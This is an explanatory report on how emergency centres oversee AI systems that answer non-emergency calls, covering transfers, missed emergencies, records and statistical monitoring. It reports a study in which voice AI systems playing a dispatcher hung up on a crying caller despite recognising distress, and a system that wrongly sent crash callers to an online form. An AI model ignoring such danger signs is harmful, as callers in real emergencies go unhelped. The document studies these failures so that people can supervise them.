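# Human oversight of AI intake systems in emergency services

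## How an automated intake system handles a call

An emergency communications centre answers calls for help and sends police, fire crews or an ambulance. In the United States, people reach it on two kinds of line. They dial 911 for an immediate threat to life or property or a crime in progress, according to *Community & Impact* by SNO911, the centre for Snohomish County, north of Seattle. For less urgent matters, such as noisy parties, abandoned cars, a theft the night before or a parking permit, they call a non-emergency line, which is usually a ten-digit number but in some places is 311. The trained person who answers is a call-taker, called a telecommunicator in US documents.

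Since about 2023, a growing number of centres have used software to answer non-emergency calls before a call-taker does. The intake system works out what the caller needs, then gives information, refers them elsewhere, takes a report or transfers the call to a person. Staff oversee the system by listening to recordings, reading transcripts, reviewing which calls it passed on and which it ended itself, and getting it corrected when it goes wrong. On many calls, nobody at the centre speaks to the caller, so a later check may be the first chance anyone has to notice a mistake.

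Centres buy the software largely because the same people usually answer both emergency and non-emergency lines, and they take 911 calls first. In WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026), Steven Summerlin, the 911 manager in Norfolk, Virginia, says non-emergency callers sat on hold for minutes, often for an answer they could have found on the web. The non-emergency line is often the busier one. In the Seattle area, King County's *Call statistics* shows non-emergency calls as the largest category in every month from October 2025 to September 2026, while the industry standard requires centres to answer 90% of 911 calls within 15 seconds.

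There is also a safety argument for automated intake. SNO911's *Aurelian Primer* (2024), a notice to local police and fire agencies, points out that people who called the wrong line with an emergency used to wait in the same queue as everyone else. Software answers immediately and can move those callers ahead. Any fair test of an intake system therefore has to compare it with the old queue, where delays harmed people whom nobody counted.

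### One call, step by step

KIRO 7 (2026) printed the transcript of a demonstration call to Kitsap 911, a centre west of Seattle. A woman calls because someone has smashed her car window and stolen her purse. The system, Ava, from the Seattle start-up Aurelian, answers and introduces itself as an automated assistant. Some centres also use the greeting to screen for emergencies first. In Virginia Beach, callers hear a priority option for true emergencies before they describe their problem, according to GovTech's *When Trouble Calls, Virginia Beach, Va., Lets AI Answer*.

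Next, the software turns speech into text. In the usual design, every later step uses that text, so a word the recogniser gets wrong stays wrong unless the answer to a later question happens to correct it.

The system then has to determine what the call is about. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Auto311*, analysed 11,796 recordings of non-emergency calls from Nashville and built a research prototype that predicts the type of incident while the caller is still talking. The system uses this prediction to choose which report to fill in, then takes the details from the conversation. Its confidence in the information it has so far influences what it asks next. On real call data, the prototype reached an average F1 score of 92.54% for incident type (F1 combines how many of the system's labels were right with how many of the true cases it found). That is a good score for sorting routine complaints,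 but it does not measure how well a system recognises danger.

The follow-up questions depend on the type of call. For the stolen purse, Ava asks the caller where the car was, what the purse's contents were worth and whether it has her correct phone number. It then explains that the city usually takes such reports online, offers to text her a link, and sends it when she agrees.

The system checks for danger throughout the call. In a second Kitsap demonstration, the caller thinks he is following a drunk driver, so the system flags a potential emergency and asks him to stay on the line for a dispatcher. Signs of danger can also appear late in a call. In ClickOrlando's *Isn't here to take your job* (2025), Volusia County's sheriff describes a caller who reported a crash with no injuries. A passenger then mentioned chest pains, and the system transferred the call.

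A call can end in five ways. The system may answer the question, such as where the storm shelters are. It may text a link, as it did for the stolen purse. It may take a report. When a reporter for FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* made a mock call about a car parked in a fire lane, the system asked questions for about three minutes, then said a dispatcher would review the call. It may transfer the caller. Or the caller may hang up, possibly because they got the answer, lost patience or decided to dial 911 instead.

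The system makes a safety transfer when it detects signs of danger or an emergency. It makes every other transfer because the caller asked for a person, the system could not help, or the request needs staff. The type of transfer determines how long the caller waits. In Snohomish County, a detected emergency goes to the emergency queue, while a caller who asks for a person joins the non-emergency queue and may still sit on hold. In Clark County, Washington, the system passes along the details it has gathered when it transfers an emergency call, so the caller does not have to start again, according to CRESA's *Meet AVA*.

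A closed call is one that the system ended without a call-taker speaking to the caller, though staff may still read a record of it. Aurelian's *MACC 911*, a vendor's case study from Grant County, Washington, reports that about 15,000 calls in the first two months produced about 7,000 calls for service, meaning requests for some response. Only 20% of callers, or about 3,000 people, spoke to a human, so at least 4,000 of those requests came from callers who did not. For these requests, call-takers spent about 30 seconds reading instead of three minutes or more talking to the caller.

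### Phrase lists and conversational agents

Arlington County, Virginia, built an older kind of system and published how it works. Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* reports that the county handled 264,414 administrative calls and 78,552 emergency calls in 2022. (A PSAP, or public safety answering point, is another US name for an emergency call centre.) Staff logged 24,097 calls about fire alarms and 19,318 about towed or repossessed vehicles. Together, these calls took up three hours of every shift.

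In spring 2023 the county moved its non-emergency line onto Amazon's cloud call-centre service. For about 30 days the software asked callers why they were calling and stored their replies. The county grouped replies that meant the same thing and built workflows, which are fixed sequences of prompts, for the common reasons. The first workflow dealt with storms, after a line of violent thunderstorms led to many calls about fallen trees and dead traffic lights.

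The software compares the caller's words with the list of utterances for each workflow. If it finds a match, it asks whether the caller is ringing about a storm. It sends callers who say no to a call-taker and offers to text those who say yes a link to the county's reporting page. If the caller accepts, the software sends the message, thanks the caller and disconnects. Callers can opt out at several points and join the ordinary queue.

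A supervisor can check such a system almost like a flow chart, tracing an error to a phrase on the wrong list or a workflow with the wrong link. Problems arise from what the lists leave out. A report of a fallen tree could match "storm" whether or not someone is under it, and the steps Kane sets out include no question that would reveal this. The county relies on the greeting, which tells people with an emergency to hang up and dial 911.

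Arlington logged 74,601 workflow interactions between 28 May 2024 and 15 February 2025, about 285 a day. Kane treats these as diverted calls, although a caller who enters a workflow can still leave it for the queue. There were 22,167 fewer administrative calls in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022. Some of that drop occurred because the county hired a contractor to manage private tow notifications, since tow calls alone had numbered roughly 9,700 per half-year.

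Newer systems replace the phrase lists with a large language model, software that composes its own replies. Callers can speak in their own words, and the system can ask what they meant or adjust its response when they add something. Norfolk trained its system on city websites and its staff's documented procedures, according to WTKR's *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*. Arlington was also launching a bot that draws on the county's public pages. In Brown County, Wisconsin, the centre's operations manager tells Goska in *Brown County dispatch employs AI to answer non-emergency calls* that the system detects frustration and worrying background sounds and transfers the caller right away. She gives no figures for how often it does this correctly.

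With a language model, supervisors have no flow chart to check. The model may answer two similar callers differently, and there is no complete list of phrases to inspect, so supervisors have to judge it largely by the calls it has taken. Many products combine a language model with scripted steps. Virginia Beach's system lets callers speak freely and then maps what they say to set workflows. Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%* retells a local television report from Craighead County, where the words "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" send a caller straight to a dispatcher.

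### How widely centres use them

In May 2024, fewer than a dozen localities in seven states were using or testing this kind of software, according to Stateline reporting relayed in NCJA's *AI bots help understaffed overworked 911 dispatch centers*. By October 2026, Aurelian alone served more than 60 agencies with over 15 million residents, according to the vendor's figures in CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. About 35% of Washington State's centres used Aurelian in May 2026, according to a press release in Kitsap Daily News' *Kitsap 911 adds AI non-emergency line* (2026).

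Utah may be further along. FOX 13 Now's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley* reports that 24 of the state's 28 centres use such systems, but does not name the products or the source of the count. The Salt Lake Valley centre, which receives some 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, plans to start on 4 December 2026, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office launched its system in March (Figueroa, 2026). Nearly all of these centres keep the software off 911 calls. New Orleans is an exception and uses it for some car-crash calls, according to OPCD's *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (2026).

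The CBS report gives two incompatible call totals for the system in Lake County, Indiana: more than 35,000 in six months and more than 444,000 so far this year. Lake County Emergency Communications says its staff answer more than 670,000 telephone calls a year, so the larger figure is about eight months of calls to the whole centre and is probably the centre's total. The smaller figure is plausible, but the county's page does not confirm it.

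Agencies most often quote the deflection rate, the share of calls kept away from call-takers, but they do not all count it the same way. Virginia Beach's 44 to 45% includes calls the system sent to other city departments. Norfolk says its system handles over 40% of calls, Brown County reports about 60% in its first month, and Aurelian claims an average of 70% across its customers. The best public numbers come from Jefferson County, Colorado, because they are plain monthly counts. In Jeffcom 911's *Jeffcom Monthly Report April 2026* (2026), the bot received 25,280 non-emergency calls and staff processed 13,997. If all the calls that staff processed came through the bot first, the bot deflected 45%. One month's rate is a poor guide to the next, since the same calculation gives 35% for May 2025, with an earlier bot, and 54% for January 2026, just after the centre installed the present one.

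### What the record must hold

Someone who reviews a call a week later has only what the system and the centre stored. To judge the call, that person needs:

- the audio, because the transcript contains only what the software recognised, and a misheard "chest pain" may look harmless on the page;
- the transcript, which staff can search and skim far faster than they can listen;
- the request that the system detected, with any change during the call;
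- the reason for a transfer, whether a sign of danger, the caller's wish, a failure to understand or a subject that the centre reserves for people;
- the times at which the call began, the sign of danger appeared, the transfer started and a call-taker picked up;
- the ending, including who hung up and which link or instruction the caller received;
- the software version, together with the prompts, workflows and local information in force that day;
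- a link to any dispatch record, the incident entry from which the centre sends responders.

The version of the system that handled a call is easy to overlook until an error turns up. In its early days, the Craighead County system told some people who reported car crashes to file a report online, although dispatchers there send an officer to every crash. After correcting a rule like that, staff can use the version recorded for each call to find the other callers who got the old instruction.

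According to Snohomish County's notice, when the system takes a report, dispatchers receive a "card" with structured details and access to the full transcript. If they copy it into the dispatch record, the first line marks the report as computer-generated. Responders who meet something unexpected can email the centre. However, a call that ends with an answer or a texted link may create no dispatch record, in which case no responder would be able to report a problem.

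### The two basic errors

A missed emergency is a call that needed an urgent human response but that the system closed, redirected or delayed. A needless transfer is a call that the system sent to a call-taker as a possible emergency but that was not one. If a centre sets its system to flag possible emergencies on weaker evidence, it will usually miss fewer emergencies but interrupt call-takers with more needless transfers.

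A missed emergency is more serious than a needless transfer and harder to notice. The call-taker who answers a needless transfer recognizes the mistake within seconds, and it wastes a few minutes. Someone may die when the system misses an emergency, and if the system closed the call, no call-taker heard it.

A hypothetical centre receives 100,000 calls a year on its non-emergency line, of which 2,000 are real emergencies.

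| What the system does (invented centre) | Calls a year | Real emergencies among them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety transfers | 6,000 | 1,990 |
| Other transfers | 44,000 | 0 |
| Closed calls | 50,000 | 10 |
| All calls | 100,000 | 2,000 |

This system catches 99.5% of the emergencies, but 4,010 of its safety transfers, two out of every three, are needless. Its deflection rate is 50%, meaning it closes half of all calls without transferring them to a person. One in 5,000 of those closed calls is a missed emergency.

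The deflection rate in this example is within the range that agencies report. The 6% rate of safety transfers matches the first 48 hours of Snohomish County's system, when it flagged 149 of roughly 2,500 calls as potential emergencies, though a severe storm had tripled the usual call volume. The 2,000 emergencies, the 10 misses and the zero in the second row are assumptions. In practice, the second row might not be zero, because a caller having a heart attack might just ask for a person and be put in the slow queue, and the delay would make the call a missed emergency.

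Supervisors at the hypothetical centre would get the first column of numbers from phone logs. Call-takers would learn which safety transfers were real as they answered them. The centre would not know about the 10 cases until a caller rang back or complained, or until somebody reviewed the right call out of 50,000.

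## Transfers to a human and what repeated safety transfers show

An intake system transfers each call to whichever call-taker is free. A call-taker who gets a needless transfer about fireworks on Tuesday does not know that two colleagues had the same kind on Monday, or that the caller has already rung twice. Supervisors have to find these repeats, and to do so they need to know what makes the system transfer a call.

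### What makes the system transfer a call

Motorola Solutions' fact sheet *Non-Emergency Call Agent* (2026) gives one of the fuller public lists of reasons for transferring a call to a human. The software checks every utterance for signs of an emergency and transfers the call as soon as it finds one. It also has "safety nets" for repeat callers, long silences and calls that go on too long, and callers can ask for a person at any point. A silent caller may be hiding or may have collapsed, and a very long call may mean that the software is making no progress. The company does not state how many calls make a repeat caller, how many seconds count as a long silence, or when a call becomes too long.

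Another vendor's guide, Prepared's *How AI Voice Assistants Help 911 Centers Triage Non-Emergency Calls*, lists injury, weapons, fire, active danger and distress as reasons to transfer a call to a person. Each centre writes its own plain-language rules for each kind of call. A rule for lost dogs, for example, can transfer the caller if the dog has bitten someone. In a demonstration, a caller reported a downed power line that was not sparking, then mentioned sparks and people walking towards it. The software transferred the call without finishing its questions. The company does not report how often this works on real calls.

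Some triggers are single words or sounds, such as the three words on Craighead County's list. Brian Carrara, who runs the Willamette Valley Communications Center in Oregon, tells Norcross (2026), in *Have a non-emergency?*, that Aurelian's Ava transfers a caller who says "dispatcher" three times or whose call has a gunshot in the background. Centres rarely give such a specific number, but this one measures how insistent the caller is, and someone who is ill or frightened may ask only once. Norfolk has a list that includes "gunshot", "not breathing" and "unconscious", but according to WTKR it uses these words to alert other staff to 911 calls that a person has already answered.

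Carrara also says that Ava "can hear the anxiety" in a caller's voice, and Brown County's manager says her system detects frustration. Neither centre has published a test of these claims, and the nearest independent evidence is discouraging. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, had four voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba play a 911 dispatcher returning a dropped call. The caller cried while insisting that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five of their runs. Three of them reliably identified the distress when the researchers played them the recording and asked about it, but they did not act on it during the call. The researchers then told the systems to pay attention to the caller's voice, and in a stricter version not to act on the words alone. Only one run in 40 ended differently.

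These were general-purpose models with synthetic callers, and a product that a centre has configured might do better. A more basic problem is that many intake systems turn speech into text before deciding anything, which removes the caller's tone of voice unless a separate component analyses the audio. A centre that wants to rely on distress as a trigger should ask the vendor to run the system on recordings of the centre's own callers, including some who played down what was happening.

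Most centres describe their transfer triggers only in general terms. In Washington State, SECOMM's *Aurelian Call Assistant* tells residents that the system transfers calls it identifies as "urgent or complex". The director of the Salt Lake Valley centre told KSL that its planned system is "set very sensitive". In Florida, FOX 13's *Plant City Police Department launches A.I. dispatcher for non-emergency calls* notes that officials have not detailed the thresholds for recognising a crime or crisis. There is a reasonable case for keeping thresholds from the public, since callers who knew the right word could use it to jump the queue, but supervisors need to know them to tell whether the vendor has changed them.

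AI intake systems transfer calls when they detect danger, and also when they cannot handle a request. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office routes the two differently. According to Police1's *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*, its system can send a crime in progress to the emergency line, while a caller it cannot work out how to help joins the queue for a 911 operator. East Ridge News Online describes an assistant called Evelyn that transfers callers to a live call-taker both when it detects any indication of an emergency and when it does not yet handle the subject. If the log records both kinds as "transferred", reviewers must open every call to separate the emergencies from the requests the software could not handle.

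### When the same caller or address comes up again

If the system transfers someone to a human three times in two days, that person may be in continuing danger, or the system may keep failing them, for instance by misunderstanding their accent or mishearing their street name.

Vendors do not publish their repeat-caller thresholds, but England's health service does. NHS Digital's *What is the Repeat Caller Service?* explains how the software for NHS 111, a telephone line for urgent medical advice, searches for earlier calls at the start of each new one. If the patient has already called twice in the past 96 hours, the third call must go at least to a clinician, along with the records of the earlier calls. The software searches by the patient's NHS number if staff have verified it. Otherwise it compares first name, last name, date of birth, gender and postcode. Four matches out of five confirm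 a repeat caller, while three count as a "partial" match, which the call handler then checks with the caller.

The health service had in mind the case of Penny Campbell, a London woman who died of septicaemia despite calling an out-of-hours service eight times, as Pulse's *NHS 111 redirecting ‘frequent fliers’ back to GPs* recalls. Even so, Pulse's *Frequent NHS 111 callers will be given priority GP appointments* reports that during the pilot phase providers routinely sent repeat callers back to their GP practices, until the government stepped in. A supervisor should therefore check both whether the system detected the third call and what happened after it.

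A police or fire centre has less to match on, usually a telephone number and an address. Families share phones, and one address may be a block of 80 flats. It seems safer to match on either one and let a person discard the coincidental matches. The centre would also need to keep records for longer than NHS Digital, which deletes its copies after 96 hours, to catch a neighbour dispute that flares up every Saturday.

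Primary Care 24's *Repeat Out-of-Hours Calls About the Same Patient in a Short Time Period* (2020), the written procedure of an English out-of-hours medical service, is a usable model for what the reviewer should open. It applies from the second call, and it suggests that staff consider the same approach for calls up to a week apart. The clinician reads the notes of the earlier calls before deciding what to do. By default, the clinician offers to see the patient in person and must record the reason if they do not.

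A centre could easily adapt this procedure. The supervisor would open every call from the number or address in order, including the closed ones, together with any dispatch records. Reading the calls together may reveal that three apparent noise complaints about shouting next door describe a beating. The default could be for a call-taker to ring the person back the same day, or send someone to check, unless the supervisor writes down a reason not to.

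When many people call about one place within minutes, they are usually reporting the same event. Charleston County, South Carolina, uses this pattern to sort 911 calls about car crashes, according to Who's On The Move's *Charleston County 911 enhances response efficiency with new call triage system* (2026). When several calls come from within a half-mile radius over 10 minutes, a call-taker answers the first, and an automated voice asks later callers whether they are reporting the same crash. The county deserves some credit for publishing these thresholds. The calls to look for in such a cluster are those that report something different, such as a second crash nearby or a passenger trapped in the first.

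### When the same word or subject keeps causing transfers

A word that triggers many transfers may be a poor sign of danger. San Diego County's earlier keyword system would interpret "fireworks" as "fire", according to Motorola Solutions' *How SDSO is using AI to deflect 71% of non-emergency calls*. The company sold the county the replacement, so it had an incentive to emphasise the old system's faults. But the error is plausible, and any centre with "fire" on its keyword list should check for it before the Fourth of July.

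A supervisor can find such words by grouping the safety transfers by trigger and working out what share of each group call-takers found to be real emergencies. Suppose that "fire" set off 600 transfers in a year and only 30 were emergencies. Deleting the word would spare call-takers 570 interruptions, but the system might then miss the 30 emergencies. It would be better to exclude "fireworks" and "fire permit", then replay the 30 real calls to check that the system still transfers them all, since one of those callers may have said that fireworks had set a roof alight.

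This is harder with newer systems. Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, reports that San Diego's current system considers the caller's entire statement instead of listening for keywords, so there may be no single word that caused the transfers. The supervisor has to group calls by the reason the system recorded, if any, or by subject, and read a few from each group.

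When non-urgent calls about the same subject keep reaching call-takers, the system often lacks a rule for that subject. In Norfolk, staff get daily reports from Amazon, which supplies the system, and can review transcripts and recordings of calls it could not handle. They may add the missing information the next day. In Sparks, Nevada, dispatchers helped write the transfer rules, and the police department tested them for four months. According to Police1, the department plans to monitor, among other things, whether the system routes calls correctly, which kinds of non-emergency calls still reach dispatchers, and whether more rules could reduce them.

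These audits are sensible, but most of the questions are meant to find transfers to remove, and centres already have reasons to want fewer. Calls about some subjects should still go to a human, as car crashes do in Craighead County. For other subjects, the supervisor can check how the transferred calls turned out before writing a rule that lets the system close them. If 400 people called about a smell of gas and three had a leak, the 397 needless transfers are a poor reason to automate those calls. Prepared similarly advises that call types with unpredictable safety implications are weaker candidates for automation until the centre has defined when to transfer them.

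In a system like Arlington's, reviewers can also check how many callers answer "no" when the software asks whether they are calling about a storm. If many do, the list of storm phrases is too broad. Those callers do reach a person, so the concern is callers with the same kind of problem who answered "yes".

### When the caller gives up and rings again

Some repeAT transfers happen because nobody answers the first one. The system correctly transfers a caller to the queue, but the caller gets no answer, hangs up and tries again later. The system then logs two successful transfers, even though nobody has helped the caller.

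These cases can inflate the deflection rate. The earlier calculation for Jefferson County subtracted the calls that staff processed from the calls that the bot received. If a centre counts only the calls that staff answered, every caller who gives up in the queue is counted as deflected.

A hang-up during a safety transfer is also ambiguous. In the Kitsap demonstration that KIRO 7 printed, Ava asks a man following a suspected drunk driver to stay on the line "or you may hang up and dial 911". If he hangs up and dials 911, he appears as an abandoned transfer in the non-emergency log and as a new caller in the 911 log. To tell him apart from someone who passed out, the supervisor has to find the same number in the 911 log within the next minute or two. If it isn't there, a call-taker should call the number back immediately, because next week's review would be too late.

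It helps to group one person's calls about the same problem into a single case and measure the time from the first call to the first conversation with a human. A caller who waits six minutes twice, with an hour between the waits, is then counted as going 72 minutes without help, whereas the phone system would report an average wait of six minutes.

### Measuring whether transfers work

At the invented centre, 1,990 of the 6,000 safety transfers (33%) were real emergencies. To calculate this share, the centre needs call-takers to record whether each transfer was an emergency when they finish it. Dispatch records are a poor substitute because centres also create them for non-emergencies, such as stolen bicycles. A centre might well accept a share of 33% to avoid missing a heart attack. The 4,010 needless transfers come to 11 a day and, at three minutes each, take up about half an hour of staff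 time daily, spread over everyone on duty.

The more important measure is the share of all emergencies that the system transferred as emergencies, which is 1,990 of 2,000, or 99.5%. The centre cannot calculate this from its transfers, because the 10 emergencies that the system missed are among the closed calls. If the system had closed 500 emergencies instead of 10, the share would have fallen to about 80%, but the transfer log would still have shown 6,000 safety transfers and 1,990 real emergencies. So when a vendor reports that its system catches nearly every emergency, the first question is how the missed emergencies were counted.

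Call-takers eventually hear any emergencies hidden among the other transfers, so the centre can count them if staff can mark those calls.

A centre can partly check for unseen misses if it prepares before launch. Prepared recommends setting a baseline and then measuring the escalation rate, among other things, at 30 and 90 days. There is no escalation rate before launch, but call-takers can count how many callers on the non-emergency line have a real emergency. If they find 2% in the months before launch and only 1.5% afterwards, either fewer people are calling that line with emergencies or the system is closing some of their calls. If the new greeting tells people to hang up and dial 911, it may account for part of the fall, but the centre still has to explain the rest.

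The time to transfer should be measured from when the caller first mentions danger to when the system starts the transfer. Many logs record when the software recognised the danger but not when the caller first mentioned it. If a caller says "he has a knife" and the system asks two more questions before reacting, these logs will not show that delay. Someone has to listen to a sample of recordings and note when the caller first mentioned the danger.

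The transfer wait runs from the start of the transfer until a call-taker picks up. On one Tuesday in March 2026, according to Figueroa, callers whom San Diego's system sent to dispatchers waited an average of 128 seconds, down from 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. If the two days are typical, that is a real improvement for people with ordinary questions. But 128 seconds would be dreadful in an emergency, and the average does not separate emergencies from other calls. Even an average for safety transfers alone can hide long waits. If 98 callers wait five seconds and two wait five minutes, the average is 11 seconds. Centres should also report the longest waits, and a supervisor should review each of those calls.

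### Charting the safety-transfer rate

The share of calls that become safety transfers goes up and down by chance. A control chart helps a supervisor decide when a change is too large to be chance. It plots that share for each day or week, with a line at the long-run average and limits above and below it.

Arafah (2022), in *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan*, gives the standard formula for a chart of proportions. If p is the average rate and n is the number of calls in the period, the limits are

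p ± 3√(p(1−p)/n)

The invented centre receives about 274 calls a day and has a safety-transfer rate of 6%. The square root of 0.06 × 0.94 / 274 is 0.0143, so an ordinary chance fluctuation in the daily rate is 1.43 percentage points. The daily limits lie three times that, or 4.3 points, on either side of the average, at 1.7% and 10.3%.

Now suppose a software update halves the rate to 3%. The table gives the limits for three charting periods and how long it would usually take for a point to fall below the lower limit.

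| Each point covers | Calls | Lower limit | Upper limit | Typical wait until a halved rate shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A day | 274 | 1.7% | 10.3% | 12 days |
| A week | 1,923 | 4.4% | 7.6% | 1 week |
| A month | 8,333 | 5.2% | 6.8% | 1 month |

On the daily chart, 3% is well inside the limits, and a point would fall below them on only about one day in 12. The weekly chart would almost certainly show the change after the first full week. The monthly chart has tighter limits, but the centre would have to wait a month to see the change.

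The daily chart does better with an extra rule that Arafah describes, which signals when eight points in a row fall on the same side of the average. If the rate halved, nearly every day would fall below 6%, so the signal would usually come on the eighth day. In a stable system, chance alone would set off this rule roughly once every eight months.

Storms, holidays and Saturday nights change both the number of calls and the mix, so the rate varies more than the formula assumes. With large samples, the formula then sets the limits too narrowly, and the chart raises false alarms. Arafah uses a correction devised by the statistician David Laney, which measures how much the points vary from one to the next and widens the limits to match. If the invented centre's weekly rate varied one and a half times as much as chance predicts, the limits would move to 3.6% and 8.4%, and the halved rate of 3%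 would still fall outside them. If it varied twice as much as chance predicts, the lower limit would be 2.8%, and a week at 3% would fall within the limits.

Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, warn that limits are less reliable when they rest on fewer than about 20 to 25 points, which take about five months to collect on a weekly chart. At Prepared's 90-day review, the centre would have only 12 or 13 points. If the vendor updates its software every few weeks, the centre may never collect 20 points on a single version. The supervisor should mark each update on the chart and treat early limits as provisional. Anhøj and colleagues add that such charts detect small or gradual changes poorly.

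If the invented centre's missed emergencies rose from 10 to 100 a year because the system began to close calls that it used to transfer, its safety transfers would drop from 6,000 to 5,910. The rate would fall from 6% to 5.91%, too small a change for any control chart to detect. A control chart can catch a broken trigger or a changed threshold, but someone still has to review closed calls to find rare misses.

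### Why a fall needs as much attention as a rise

When the transfer rate jumps, call-takers notice because they get more calls, and someone will complain by the end of the shift. The cause may be a storm, a new trigger word or an update that made the system more cautious.

A third of the safety transfers at the invented centre were emergencies, but nobody complains when the number of transfers falls. Staff have an easier week and the deflection rate probably goes up. Ordinary quality control encourages the same reaction, although a safety transfer is not a defect. Reynolds, of Virginia Polytechnic Institute, writes that most control charts look for a rise in the proportion of defective items, and that a fall mainly interests someone who wants to document an improvement.

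A sudden fall in safety transfers may have a harmless cause, such as staff having just stopped "fireworks" from counting as "fire". To check, the supervisor can chart real emergencies separately from needless transfers. The invented centre averages 115 safety transfers a week, of which about 38 are real emergencies. If the total drops to 70 and the real ones stay near 38, the correction probably worked. If the real ones also fall, say to 20, the system may be closing emergencies or sending them to the slow queue.

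In that case the supervisor should first check what changed that week, including the software version, the trigger list and the telephone routing. Staff can test each trigger with a call that ought to set it off. They should compare the number of transfers recorded by the intake system with the number of calls that arrived according to the phone system, since a broken line can lose callers whom the software has recorded as transferred. They should also search that week's closed calls for the words and subjects that used to cause transfers, and listen to those calls first.

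## Unresolved, abandoned and wrongly closed cases

A call that ends without reaching a call-taker may still need action. To find mistakes among these calls, a supervisor should split them into four groups: reports that the system took but nobody has read yet, calls that the caller abandoned, calls that the system redirected to a web form or another agency, and calls that the system marked as resolved. The table divides the invented centre's 50,000 closed calls into these groups. The total includes people who hung up on the system, because no call-taker spoke to them either.

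| Group (invented centre) | Calls a year | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Reports awaiting a person | 20,000 | Long waits, wrong addresses, signs of danger that the system did not flag |
| Abandoned calls | 4,000 | The point at which the caller hung up, and whether they then reached 911 |
| Sent to a web form or another agency | 12,000 | Callers who needed a response, and forms that nobody finished |
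| Marked resolved | 14,000 | Callers who did not get what they asked for, or who rang again |

### Reports that wait for a person

These calls end with a promise of human review. *New AI system at MACC has successful first few months* (Beston, 2024) prints a sample call from Grant County, Washington, in which the system tells someone who has found a dog that a person will review the information "and follow up if needed". A FOX 13 Seattle reporter heard a similar message in Snohomish County. A caller who hears this has good reason to stop trying, so any follow-up depends on whoever reads the report.

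In Snohomish County, a dispatcher reads the report, using the card and transcript that the system sends. The public accounts don't state how soon this happens, whether dispatchers usually read the whole transcript or only the card, or whether anyone looks at calls that produced no report. During the storm at its launch, the system made the 149 safety transfers and texted utility information to 400 callers. There is no published breakdown of how the remaining calls from those 48 hours, almost 2,000 of them, ended.

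In Anoka County, Minnesota, the system takes notes for staff to read later. Tanner Ess, a dispatcher, says in FOX 9's *Anoka County AI* that staff check the transcript to make sure the details are accurate. He was speaking before the full launch and gave no time limit for this check. Checking a report against its transcript will catch details the software left out or copied wrongly, but not errors in the transcript itself. Volusia County's sheriff admits in WFTV's *AI used at Volusia County's 911 call center* that the system has trouble with some local street names, which staff then correct. Staff can only correct names that look wrong, so if the software replaces one real street with another, someone has to play the recording or ring the caller to find out.

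Lake County, Indiana, has disclosed the least. Its executive director told CBS News that a staff member still checks the system's work, but did not say whether that person checks every call or only a sample, reads reports or listens to recordings, or does the checks the same day. The system answered about 35,000 calls in six months, or 190 a day. At the 30 seconds per report that Aurelian claims for Grant County, one person could read a day's reports in a little over an hour and a half. Listening to 190 three-minute recordings would take more than nine hours, so one person is unlikely to do that.

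Volusia County describes its checks more fully. A shift commander says in FOX 35's *Volusia County using AI to help with non-emergency calls* that staff read each report in full and add a short note about what happened. Ron Huth, a dispatcher for 32 years, told ClickOrlando that they check that the entry makes sense before sending it on. A supervisor also watches live transcripts of the calls, according to Volusia Sheriff's Office's *VSO deploying A.I. assistant for non-emergency calls* (2025). The centre received 983 non-emergency calls a day in 2024. If each lasts three minutes, an average of about two are in progress at any moment, which one person can follow. A storm would bring more calls at once. Aurelian's chief executive says the software has held as many as 300 conversations at once in training, which is more than anyone could monitor.

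Some centres claim to review every call their system handles. Waukesha County (2026), in Wisconsin, reports that a dispatcher reviews all non-emergency calls after the system has processed them. The Idaho Falls police make a similar claim in a news release printed in KIFI's *Idaho Falls/Bonneville County ECC launches AI to answer non-emergency calls*, which describes staff reviewing calls for accuracy and then dispatching them to first responders. That process suits a report of a road hazard, but not a call that ended with a link to the records office, because there is nothing to dispatch. Centres that claim to review every call should specify whether they include calls that produced no report.

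### The oldest unread report

A centre should display the age of its oldest unread report, counted from the end of the call. If that age is eight minutes, a person has read every earlier report, and any emergency hidden in the queue has been there for at most eight minutes. This limit holds however often the software makes mistakes, so the age is a measure of safety as well as workload. The number of unread reports gives no such limit, because forty reports may all have arrived in the past ten minutes, while a single report may have been there since yesterday.

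Leaving a report unread may also keep it from the agency that would deal with the problem. At the centre in Benton County, Washington, a dispatcher reads the information before deciding where to forward it, according to the Tri-City Herald (2026).

The queue grows fastest when staff have the least time to read. Anoka County's director told CBS News about a day when four simultaneous structure fires and then a grass fire overwhelmed the centre. Lompoc, California, often has only two dispatchers on duty, according to KSBY's *Lompoc Police Department sees early success with new AI dispatch system*. The software keeps taking reports while staff are busy. If 60 reports arrive each hour during two hours of emergencies, staff come back to 120 reports and an hour of reading. If they start with the newest, the first caller will have waited at least three hours.

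The nearest thing to a published time limit comes from Grant County, whose technical services manager told Beston that dispatchers process requests "within minutes". He gave no figures for how often they do. A centre could set an alarm for unread reports at, for example, ten minutes and decide in advance who stops other work to read them when it sounds. The alarm should be timed from the intake system's log, because a report lost on its way to the dispatch software would never appear in the dispatch queue. The timer should stop only when someone records a decision. Otherwise, a report could look read when a dispatcher had only opened it before being pulled away by a 911 call.

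### Callers who hang up

Many callers hang up for good reasons. For example, a caller may hear the greeting, realise they have an emergency and hang up to dial 911 as instructed.

In Grant County, some callers hung up because the software took a couple of seconds longer to reply when there was loud background noise. This delay may lose some of the callers who most need help, since loud places include the side of a highway after a crash and a house where people are fighting. The managers seem to have treated it mainly as a source of frustration. In 2024 the centre was working on faster models to fix it.

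Supervisors can sort abandoned calls by when the caller left: during the greeting, in a pause, after describing the problem, or when the system offered a web link. Staff should first follow up with callers who had described a problem, because they are known to need help and nobody is dealing with it. As with abandoned transfers, staff should look for the caller's number in the 911 log. If it is not there, a call-taker should read what the caller said before ringing back, since a ringing phone can reveal someone who is hiding.

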